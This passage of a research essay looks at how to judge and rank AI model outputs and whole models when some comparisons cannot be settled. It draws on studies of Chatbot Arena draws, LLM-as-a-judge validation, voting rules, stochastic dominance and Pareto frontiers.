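Asking the same person again does not settle whether they consider two answers equal or cannot rank them. Tan and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality, the model of human choice that AI researchers use most often. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the better option. If someone splits their choices evenly between answers A and B, under this model that can mean equal utilities (a tie) or a β close to 0 (noise), but no setting represents a person who cannot rank the answers.

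### What a draw means

On Chatbot Arena, users who compare two models' responses can choose the left, the right or a draw. Draws make up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in the three public datasets that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. The largest has 106,000 votes on 55 text models.

Rating systems borrowed from games such as chess treat a draw as a sign that the two players are equally strong. Under Elo, each vote changes a model's rating like this:

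new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the rating changes. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)). A model rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1000. With K = 32, a draw lowers its rating by about 4.5 points and raises the weaker model's by the same amount.

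Tang and colleagues doubted that draws should be treated this way. They went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted the draws but did not update the ratings after them. Leaving out these updates improved the predictions for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for a version of the Bradley-Terry model that updates after each vote. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

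The gains from ignoring draws are small, and the predictions are still fairly poor. On votes about search tools, for example, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, while always guessing "draw" would be right 30% to 40% of the time. But if draws showed that two models were equally strong, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

Draws depended more on the user's question than on how close the models' ratings were. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of ordinary queries ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest ones would. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps between the models' ratings, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

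Most of the extra draws on easy queries are probably real ties between outputs. If a user asks for the capital of France and both models say Paris, the answers may well be equally good, even if one model is much stronger. So a draw can be good evidence that two outputs are equally good but poor evidence of how the models compare.

The study provides little evidence that incomparability causes many draws. If it did, draws should be common on subjective queries, where one response may be more original and the other clearer, but users were more likely to choose a winner on queries rated 5 for subjectivity. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may bring out stronger reactions. But users who could not rank two poems may have picked one anyway, because the form had no separate option for pairs they could not rank. An AI model assigned the difficulty and subjectivity ratings, and most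 of the middle ratings showed no clear effect.

### Accepting more than one answer

Forms with only "yes" and "no" hide even more. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where a rater selects one option, with response-set ratings, where the rater selects every option they consider reasonable.

Suppose two panels of 100 people decide whether answer B, the one with the demeaning stereotype, is harmful:

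| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Forced choice of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Panel 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

In the second panel, half of the 80 people who accept either answer pick "yes" when they have to choose. Both panels therefore give 60 votes for "yes" and 40 for "no". But the first panel is split between two firm views, while everyone in the second would accept "yes" and most would also accept "no".

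Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot show which answers raters would accept unless the form has a separate option for each set of answers a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, as long as raters know to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with "maybe" was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item on one without it.

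Human ratings can vary because raters interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or accept several answers but have to pick one. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, for instance, or whether a remark is toxic in a particular culture. In the simulations, forcing raters to pick one answer usually had more effect on which AI judge was selected than careless errors did, even when raters made errors 30% of the time.

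This becomes a practical problem when a developer picks an AI judge because it agrees with people's ratings. Guerdan and colleagues tested five AI judges on a public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In the data, "not toxic" and "hard to say" are one category, so nobody knows how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues called this unknown share β (unrelated to the β in the model of choice) and tried several values. For each value, they measured how often each judge would allow or block the same comments as the raters. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label.

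| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual method compares the judge's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. It leads to choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every value of β. At β = 0.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 0.55, about 34% less than the 0.84 from Mistral Small.

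That figure depends on an assumption about the raters, because nobody asked them for response sets. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings gave values of 0.32 and 0.44 when asked, but the other three gave values between 0.04 and 0.11. Mistral Small's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 would also be expected of a judge that blocks nearly everything, because a higher β makes more comments count as toxic. It may therefore have won without being good at telling toxic comments from others.

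The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), is broader, covering 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked with the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than those picked with response sets. This is the worst case, so the typical gap may be much smaller.

None of this shows that outputs are incomparable. According to *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a rating task can lack a single correct answer because the instruction gives too little context (ambiguity) or because a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined (vagueness). Both can affect the label for a single output without affecting comparisons between outputs. A rater might accept either "harmful" or "not harmful" as a label for A and for A+, and still have no doubt that A is more harmful.

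Response sets, which let a rater accept more than one answer, could be more revealing for pairs. If the options are "A is more harmful", "B is more harmful" and "they are equally harmful", a rater could accept the first two and reject the third. That response would rule out a simple tie, which a forced choice cannot do. It would fit Rabinowicz's definition of parity, on which a person may reasonably prefer either item, but it would also fit a vague comparison whose result depends on how "harmful" is defined.

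### Filling the gap with a rule

AI judges often rank pairs when they have no basis for a ranking. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026.

In one experiment, a model received up to 150 statements that a person prefers one item to another, drawn from a set of 100 items. It then had to say whether the person prefers one particular item to another. If the statements link the two items in a chain, such as a over b and b over c, the answer follows. If no chain links them in either direction, the correct answer is "unknown".

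The models answered either in their own words or by picking from a list that included "there is not enough information to decide". With 150 statements, they gave the correct response this often:

| Model | No chain, own words | No chain, with option | Chain, own words | Chain, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |
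| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acknowledged the missing chain in its own words, but always did when it had the option to say that the answer was unknown. But with this option, its accuracy on pairs with a chain fell from 100% to 33%, because it often said that the answer was unknown when it was not. If half of the pairs had a chain, the option would raise its overall accuracy only from 50% to about 67%. On the same mix, Gemini would rise from 75% to 100%, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B would get slightly worse.

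The high scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B on pairs without a chain are also less impressive than they look, because with the table's chains of length nine, these two models tended to stop searching too early and conclude that no chain existed. All four models found the answer every time with chains of length three. So when an AI judge responds that it cannot rank a pair, it may have missed the reason for a ranking.

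When Claude ranked a pair without a chain, it usually compared how many other items each one beat or lost to. This is similar to scoring each output by how many others it dominates, which ranked A above B only because the list included A+. Gemini sometimes did the same. At other times it assumed the question contained a typo, or picked an item after admitting there was no chain.

Two items with no chain between them are not necessarily incomparable, because the person may prefer one and not have said so. "Not enough information to decide" describes that situation quite well. The experiment mostly shows whether a model can identify when it lacks information, and how much its answer depends on the options it is given.

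Another experiment is closer to the conflict between A and B. The model was given a person's complete ranking of 50 or 100 items and asked which of two bundles of items the person prefers. Suppose one bundle contains the person's first and fourth choices, and the other contains the second and third. The first bundle has both the best and the worst of the four items, so neither bundle dominates the other, and the ranking alone does not determine which one the person prefers.

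All four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held more than 20. The models mentioned that this rule was an assumption in at most 17% of responses. When one bundle did dominate, they were right nearly every time, so bundles in general did not confuse them. Describing the items as dishes a person likes, instead of using codes, made almost no difference.

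Noise does not explain this behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues repeated 60 of the bundle comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Neither model ever answered that it could not decide, at that setting or the usual one. Letting models write and run code did not help either, because their programs used the same rule.

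Hosseini and colleagues did not test judgements of harm, but suppose an AI judge applied a similar rule to the painkiller answers, comparing the worst rating of each answer and using the other rating only to break ties. A then counts as more harmful than B (6 against 5). A+ and B tie at 5 on their worst ratings, but B's other rating is higher (2 against 1), so B counts as more harmful than A+. The complete ranking, from most to least harmful, is C, A, B, A+. Every weight on danger from 0.52 to 0.56 gives the same ranking. A developer who saw only this judge's rankings would find them consistent and have no reason to suspect that any pair was hard to rank.

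The same study gives a reason to doubt that judges choose at random with even odds in hard cases, as Liu and colleagues assumed in their correction for missing ties. In one test, models had to say whether an item was among a person's top choices when the cut-off fell in the middle of a group of tied items. With "uncertain" as an option, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and "yes" the other 37%. When Hosseini and colleagues removed that option and had the model list the top choices first, it answered "yes" 90% of the time. Splitting the uncertain cases evenly between "yes" and "no" would have given about 69%. Asking for the list may explain part of the difference, but uncertain answers need not split evenly.

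### Ties that come from the scale

AI judges that score one output at a time produce ties between outputs that they can tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5's scores from 0 to 100 to try to pick the best of four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 possible values, so it gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores that came with the data. Picking the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

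Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie as one of the options:

| Method | Ties | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 could often detect a difference between responses whose scores were tied. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. Agreement was lower when the reference scores were close (66.3%) than when they were far apart (94.1%).

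Most of these ties therefore come from coarse measurement, and are not evidence that the responses were equally good, let alone incomparable. But the experiment cannot show how GPT-5 handles incomparable responses, because each response has one reference score, so every pair is either ranked or tied. Although a tie rate of 3.9% looks like an improvement here, a judge that almost always picks a winner would also pick one for A and B.

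About 500 of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response, which made both direct comparison and separate scoring look better than they would on realistic choices. Landesberg reports that full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget.

Coarse scores can be mistaken for incomparability. With a weight of 0.55 on danger, A+ scores 3.2 and B scores 3.35, and both round to 3. If a clearer caution lowers A+'s danger rating from 5 to 4, its score drops to 2.65, which still rounds to 3. The improvement doesn't break the tie with B, just as it wouldn't if the answers were incomparable. Comparing A+ with its improved version distinguishes the two cases, because a judge with a coarse scale gives both versions the same score, while a judge who cannot rank A+ against B can still see that the improved version is safer.

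### A format that could separate the cases

An evaluation needs more than two or three answer options, and questions about more than one pair, to tell these explanations apart. None of the experiments above tested the whole design proposed below, but some support parts of it.

A judge who compares A and B for harm would have five options:

- A is more harmful.
- B is more harmful.
- They are exactly equally harmful.
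- I understand both answers, but I cannot rank them and they are not equal.
- I am unsure and would need more facts or more time.

Unlike "not enough information to decide", the last two options distinguish pairs that cannot be ranked from pairs the judge knows too little about to rank. A judge who chooses the last option should also say what information is missing, so that the evaluator can supply it and ask again.

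The judge then compares A with A+ and, some time later, A+ with B. The comparison between A and A+ is a check that the judge notices the partial caution and thinks it reduces harm. If they do, the small-improvement argument gives their other two answers a meaning that neither has alone:

| A and B | A+ and B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A+ less harmful | A tie |
| Equal | Equal | "Equal" means "roughly equal" or "I cannot rank them" |
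| Cannot rank | Cannot rank | Incomparability, parity or vagueness |
| Cannot rank | A+ less harmful | The small improvement was enough to make the pair rankable |
| Unsure | Ranked once the judge has more facts | Ignorance |
| A more harmful | B more harmful | B lies between A and A+, or the judge is guessing |

Repeating the comparison between A and B with the order of the answers reversed helps identify guessing. A judge who thinks B lies between A and A+ should again call A more harmful than B. AI judges need this check as much as people do. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines how inconsistent AI judges are with their own earlier ratings across several kinds of text generation.

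Even careful judges need more than one round of answers. Suppose a judge sees A and B as exactly tied but enters a wrong answer 10% of the time. They would answer all three comparisons correctly 73% of the time (0.9³), so more than a quarter of true ties would look like something else. With the repeat, each pair takes four judgements instead of one, so 500 pairs take 2,000. An evaluator could save effort by using the full design only on a sample of pairs.

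An AI judge could also state a probability that A is more harmful. Landesberg found that GPT-5's stated probabilities matched its accuracy better than the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer did. The average errors were 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. However, a stated probability of 50% is as ambiguous as an even split of votes.

Judges who are offered "cannot rank" may use it to avoid difficult comparisons, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did with long chains. Evaluators can measure this by mixing in pairs that have a clear ranking. C dominates A, so a judge who answers "cannot rank" for those two is overusing the option. The pair with the lethal dose and the condescending phrase is a better control, because its ranking is clear even though neither response dominates the other. A judge who answers "cannot rank" there may be treating every conflict between dimensions as incomparability.

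If the improvement is so large that the danger rating falls from 6 to 2, B dominates the improved answer and every judge should rank the pair, whatever the relation between A and B was. An evaluator may have to try several sizes of improvement to find one that judges notice but that does not decide the comparison by itself.

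## How can whole models be compared when some outputs are unranked?

Developers usually compare outputs to decide which model to release or which version to keep training, so they must combine many judgements about single outputs into one judgement about two models.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and evaluators judge which output is less harmful for each prompt. They choose X's output on 45 prompts and Y's on 35, and cannot rank the other 20 pairs. X's share would be 45% if all 20 pairs were counted for Y, and 65% if all 20 were counted for X. The results therefore don't determine which model ranks ahead, because X leads only if at least six of the 20 are counted for it.

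Now suppose X wins 52 pairs, Y wins 38 and 10 are unranked. X's share is then between 52% and 62%, so X leads even if all 10 unranked pairs go to Y. In general, the unranked pairs can't change X's lead if X wins more than half of all pairs.

Two common shortcuts hide this difference. If the evaluators drop the unranked pairs, X wins 56% of the remaining prompts in the first case and 58% in the second. If they count each unranked pair as half a win for each model, X gets 55% and 57%. The two cases look almost the same under either shortcut, although X's lead is safe only in the second.

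The range from 45% to 65% is based on the assumption that each unranked pair could go either way independently of the others. It can be too wide if all 20 pairs are hard to rank for the same reason. Suppose each pair has one answer rated like A, which lacks a warning, and one rated like B, which contains a stereotype. X gives the A-like answer on 12 of these prompts and the B-like answer on eight. If danger has a weight above 0.5, the A-like answers are more harmful, so X wins eight of the 20 prompts, for a total of 53. If the weight is below 0.5, X wins 12, for a total of 57. At exactly 0.5, all 20 pairs tie and X leads by 45 to 35. X is therefore ahead at every weight, even though none of the 20 pairs has been ranked. But if X gave the A-like answer on all 20, its total would be 45 or 65 depending on the weight, and the models still could not be ranked.

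Counting wins also ignores severity. X could be slightly less harmful on 52 prompts but recommend a lethal dose on one of the other 48. The result also depends on the mix of prompts, especially in a benchmark like HarmBench, where copyright requests and dangerous requests seem to test different things.

Even a lead that holds however the unranked pairs are treated could be due to sampling error. If X wins 52 of 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval for its share on similar prompts runs from about 42% to 62%. An evaluator who observed a 52% share would need about 2,400 prompts to show that the true share is above half.

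### Treating a benchmark as an election

Most benchmarks average scores instead of counting wins. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, objected that an average assumes a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. They treated each task as a voter that ranks the competing systems, and offered eight voting rules for combining the rankings. These included:

- **Plurality:** count how many tasks put a system first.
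- **Borda:** give points for every place, so that with 30 systems first place earns 29 points, second place earns 28, and last place earns none.
- **Copeland:** take the number of rivals a system beats on most tasks, and subtract the number that beat it.
- **Minimax:** rank systems by their heaviest defeat against any one rival.

GLUE and SuperGLUE are two older benchmarks of language understanding. On GLUE, every reported rule chose the same winner as the average, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. On SuperGLUE, plurality and Copeland also chose a different winner.

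Rofin and colleagues counted 25 of the 30 systems on GLUE as tied under plurality and 21 under minimax, but none under Borda. However, Borda's rankings were less stable. When the researchers started with two systems and added the others one at a time, the order of the original two changed about eight times on average under Borda, about three times under Copeland and never under a plain average.

A tie under a voting rule doesn't show that the tied competitors are equally good, either overall or at anything in particular. Copeland's rule, for example, ranked the human baseline level with two language models because all three had the same number of wins minus losses against their rivals.

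Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a closely related problem, with metrics as the voters instead of tasks. Their main data came from HELM's results on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, for language models that are now old. On formal logic, three metrics ranked three of the models like this:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
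| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but on world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

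Arrow's theorem rules out a method that avoids all such faults for every possible set of rankings. But real metrics do not produce every possible set, and Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the data that make majority voting safe. They used three:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
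- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models can be split into two groups that no metric mixes. Each metric puts one group entirely above the other, but the metrics may disagree about which group is on top.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Each pattern guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking and that adding a model never changes the order of two other models. For the single-peaked and group-separable patterns, this is guaranteed only if the number of metrics is odd.

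The reason this works is easiest to see in a single-peaked set. On questions about human ageing, the models can be lined up in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate, GPT-4-0613 the briefest and GPT-3.5 the fastest. GPT-4-0613 beats GPT-4-1106 because it was briefer and faster, and it beats GPT-3.5 because it was briefer and more accurate. In a single-peaked set of three models, the middle model never comes last on any metric. The formal logic results cannot be single-peaked, because each of the three models comes last on some metric.

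Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM MMLU. The metrics were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 41% of the combinations, and at least one of the three patterns held on all subjects in 47%. The researchers usually ordered tied models alphabetically on every metric, which creates some artificial agreement between metrics. When they broke ties randomly instead, the share of combinations that were single-peaked on every subject fell to 30%.

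The next table covers only sets of three metrics with different aims. HELM MMLU combined accuracy, speed and brevity. PMLB combined accuracy with robustness, and OpenML combined accuracy with running time. Both are collections of datasets for simpler machine-learning programs.

| Benchmark | Cases | At least one pattern holds | Majority ranking is consistent | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
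| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

So a consistent ranking is often available even when none of the patterns holds. If the full ranking is inconsistent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, 19 datasets had no outright winner, and this step narrowed the list of models for 18 of them.

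But a consistent ranking is not necessarily a good one. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, majority voting was consistent 99.9% of the time. The accuracy metrics were variants of the same test, differing only in how much extra text or formatting they allowed in an answer. Whenever they agree, they outvote efficiency, so the overall ranking matches the accuracy ranking. Splitting one dimension of a harm benchmark into two near-copies could have the same effect.

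Majority voting also ignores the size of differences. If brevity is added as a third metric, the polite answer that recommends a lethal dose beats the correct answer with a faintly condescending phrase by two metrics to one whenever it is shorter. A model that gave many such answers could come first even in a consistent ranking.

### Using the size of differences

When the sizes of differences are meaningful, generalised stochastic dominance avoids that problem. It also leaves pairs unranked instead of forcing a result. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues developed it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2023) for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. They wanted to compare classifiers on several metrics and datasets at once without adding the metrics up.

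Ordinary stochastic dominance uses only the order of the ratings. It ranks one model above another if its average score is at least as high under every scoring function that increases with each rating. This leaves many pairs unranked because some of those functions are very strange. Suppose models X and Y answer two prompts. X gives one answer like A, rated (6, 1), and one like B, rated (2, 5), while Y gives two answers rated (5, 4). Y is worse on average for both danger and demeaning content. But one of the scoring functions counts only whether danger reaches 6, which happens once for X and never for Y, so ordinary stochastic dominance does not rank the models.

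Jansen and colleagues rule out such functions with a second condition. For outputs with ratings p, q, r and s, where q is at least as high as p on every dimension and r is at least as high as s, a permitted function u must satisfy:

1. u(q) > u(p) if q is also higher than p on at least one dimension.
2. u(q) − u(p) ≥ u(r) − u(s) if the step from p to q is at least as large, on every dimension, as the step from s to r.

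The function u runs from 0 for the lowest possible ratings to 1 for the highest. X is at least as harmful as Y if X's average u is at least as high as Y's for every permitted u. A function representing someone who cares only about a danger rating of 6 is no longer permitted, because the step from 5 to 6 must matter as much as the step from 4 to 5.

If both ratings are evenly spaced and every combination of ratings is possible, the permitted functions are the weighted sums with positive weights. Generalised stochastic dominance then compares the models' average ratings at every weight. X averages (4, 3) and Y averages (5, 4), so Y is more harmful by one point whatever the weight. The models can be ranked even though dominance does not rank either (6, 1) or (2, 5) against (5, 4).

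The method has a threshold, δ, the smallest increase in u that a real improvement may produce. Raising δ rules out more functions, so it can add rankings but never remove them. Jansen and colleagues compare δ to the smallest difference a person can notice, and also describe it as a way to reduce the influence of all the metrics equally.

For two evenly spaced harm ratings from 0 to 10, δ is the least that one extra point of either danger or demeaning content must add to u. Since ten points of each add up to 1, a threshold of 0.03 restricts the weight on danger to between 0.3 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.05 allows only equal weights. A threshold of 0.01 is enough to rank the lethal dose above the condescending phrase. Raising δ narrows the admissible weights towards equality, so choosing it is partly a judgement about how much each dimension matters. An evaluator who thinks danger matters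 five times as much as demeaning content should keep δ no higher than about 0.017.

A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, checks whether one model dominates another. It finds the permitted function that is least favourable to the first model. If the first model's average under that function is at least as high as the second's, the first model dominates the second.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on eight classifiers, using three metrics and 16 datasets. Ordinary stochastic dominance ranked only two of the 28 pairs. The generalised version ranked gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, above all seven others even with the threshold δ at 0. Even at the largest possible threshold, 0.0077, it could not rank random forests against boosted stumps or lasso against elastic net, but it ranked every other pair. With a full grid of ratings, only equal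 weights would have remained at that threshold, but their program included only combinations of scores that occurred in the data, so more functions remained.

A permutation test accounts for the datasets being only a sample. It pools the results of two classifiers, reassigns them at random many times, and checks whether the real advantage is larger than at least 95% of the reshuffled ones. Only one pair of classifiers passed with δ at 0, while 15 passed with δ at 0.00001, before any correction for running many tests. This tiny threshold did not change the ranking in the sample, but it helps the test because with δ at 0 the program gives every case of dominance a value of exactly zero, whether the dominance is strong or weak.

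The test starts from the assumption that the two classifiers perform identically, so passing it is good evidence of a difference in the direction of dominance but does not prove dominance.

Scores must also mean the same thing across datasets. An answer rated 6 for danger on a question about painkillers would have to be as harmful as one rated 6 on a request for bomb instructions. Jansen and colleagues think evaluators can achieve this if they specify the details carefully enough. That seems optimistic for ratings from 0 to 10, but quite reasonable for a measure such as expected hospital admissions.

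### Finding the frontier from users' votes

An evaluator who only wants to discard the weaker models does not need a full ranking. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method for finding the frontier from pairwise votes, such as those on Chatbot Arena. The method assumes that each model has a hidden score for each objective, such as code, maths or following instructions, and that votes on each objective follow the Bradley-Terry model.

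Shan and colleagues' frontier is slightly larger than the usual one because they exclude a model only if another model scores higher on every objective, whereas ordinary dominance allows ties on some. This criterion would keep A on the frontier of the four painkiller answers, along with A+ and B, because A+ is less dangerous than A but equally demeaning. They argue that someone who cares only about a tied objective has no reason to discard either model. Their guarantee also depends on clear gaps between scores.

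The method avoids estimating the hidden scores. For each model and objective, it uses the average chance of beating one of the other models:

b(i, r) = [sum over all other models j of P(i beats j on objective r)] / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of models. A model with a higher hidden score has a better chance against every opponent, so b ranks the models in the same order as the hidden scores. b is also easy to estimate, since each vote on a model against a randomly chosen opponent is a fair sample of b.

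The method then works in rounds:

1. Collect votes on every undecided model for every objective.
2. Measure how clearly the results so far place each model on or off the frontier.
3. Settle the clearest case if the evidence is strong enough, then check the remaining models again.
4. Collect more votes only on the models that are still undecided.

If the assumptions hold, the method finds the exact frontier with at least a chosen probability (95% in the experiments). In the worst case, the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models and the number of objectives, and quadruples when the smallest gap halves.

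| Votes | Objectives | Models | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 5 | 35 | 3 |
| Web search | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Images | 8 | 12 | 3 |

In general chat, an evaluator could discard 32 of the 35 models without deciding how much code matters relative to maths. If the five objectives had been independent, about 22 models would have been on the frontier instead of three, but the same models evidently tend to do well on all five. Danger and demeaning content may be less closely related, so a frontier for kinds of harm could be much larger.

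In all 100 trials on each set, the method found the same frontier as the one calculated from the full log of votes. The three simpler methods that Shan and colleagues tested needed, on average, between 1.2 and 301 times as many votes. The experiments therefore show that the method saves votes. Because the trials drew their votes from that same log, they don't show whether a larger group of users would produce the same frontiers.

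Shan and colleagues also dropped every vote for a tie or for "both bad". Draws are common in this kind of voting, and some may come from users who couldn't rank the responses. So the frontier, which identifies models that are better at different things, is based only on votes where someone picked a winner.

### Several rankings instead of one

Even on a single objective, users may want different things. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue for replacing the single leaderboard with a small portfolio of rankings. They used about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. Most of these votes are offset by votes the other way on the same two models. The global Bradley-Terry ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten.

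Moondra and colleagues fitted 389 rankings, mostly to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task or some combination of these. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model a chance of winning no higher than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.35, for example, the ranking must give the actual winner at least a 65% chance. The simplest way to build a portfolio of rankings is to start with the one that covers the most votes, then repeatedly add whichever covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same margin.

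I doubt that this shows users fall into five groups, as Moondra and colleagues suggest. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Any ranking with wide gaps between the models, together with its exact reverse, would cover every decisive vote, even if every voter chose by tossing a coin. The five rankings are not reverses of each other, but the method favours adding rankings that disagree with those already chosen.

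Some of the rankings also rest on very little data. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 50 votes and measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. In their example from Italian creative writing, one Llama model had beaten a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 had beaten a Nova model. Nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second, but the Bradley-Terry model still put all four in a single order.

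The evidence that language matters is better. Rankings fitted to one language or language family predicted votes in that group more sharply than rankings fitted to a type of task, though this was again measured on the votes used to fit them. A developer who serves mostly Polish users has good reason to look at a ranking for Slavic languages if it includes enough votes.

An evaluator can also use a portfolio as a partial order by placing one model above another only when all five rankings do. The evaluator can then report that order for everyone. If the rankings disagree about a pair, no order of that pair suits all users, even though each ranking is complete on its own. High coverage does not require the rankings to agree.

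### Conflict or too little data

An evaluator may leave two models unranked because each is better in a different respect, or because the data are too noisy to show which is better. These cases can look identical in a diagram. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment*, show the uncertainty about a ranking in the same kind of diagram used for the dominance ordering of the painkiller answers. But when their diagram leaves two items unranked, it means the data don't show which is better, not that each is better in a different respect, as with the painkiller answers.

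Wang and colleagues assume that a true ranking exists. Their confidence diagram stands for a set of possible rankings, which they build so that

P(the true ranking is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is a small error rate such as 5%. Suppose a diagram for how harmful three models are has lines from X down to Z and from Y down to Z, but none between X and Y. The data then allow two orders, X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z. One of these may drop out when more votes arrive. In the dominance diagram, by contrast, everyone already accepts the ratings of A and B, so no further data would add a line between them.

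Wang and colleagues also let a model's hidden score vary with the prompt, since a model can be strong in one field of medicine and weak in another. They can then test whether one model is better on every prompt in a domain. If the test doesn't show that it is, there may be too few comparisons, or the models' order may reverse on some prompts. More data would help only with the first problem.

The classifier results contain both kinds of uncertainty. Gradient-boosted trees dominated random forests in the sample, but the permutation test did not confirm this, so more datasets could show whether the ranking holds. Random forests and boosted stumps remained unranked in the sample at every threshold. This looks like a conflict between metrics or datasets, but with only 16 datasets, some of it could be due to chance.

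Gordienko and colleagues redrew the test questions at random to measure how much their majority rankings depended on chance. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the redrawn tests, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. A benchmark can therefore have enough data to identify the best model but not enough to rank the rest.

To tell conflict from noise, an evaluator can estimate the difference between two models separately on each dimension:

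| Danger | Demeaning content | What it means | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X clearly lower | X clearly lower | X is less harmful | Not needed |
| X clearly lower | Y clearly lower | The models conflict | No |
| X clearly lower | Unclear | X may be less harmful, or the models may conflict | Yes |
| Unclear | Unclear | Any order is possible, or a near tie | Yes, unless the models are almost equal |

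The reversal between Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 in DecepEval belongs in the second row, with the neutral and induced conditions as the two dimensions. The gaps were 55 and 16 percentage points in opposite directions, too large to be explained by chance.

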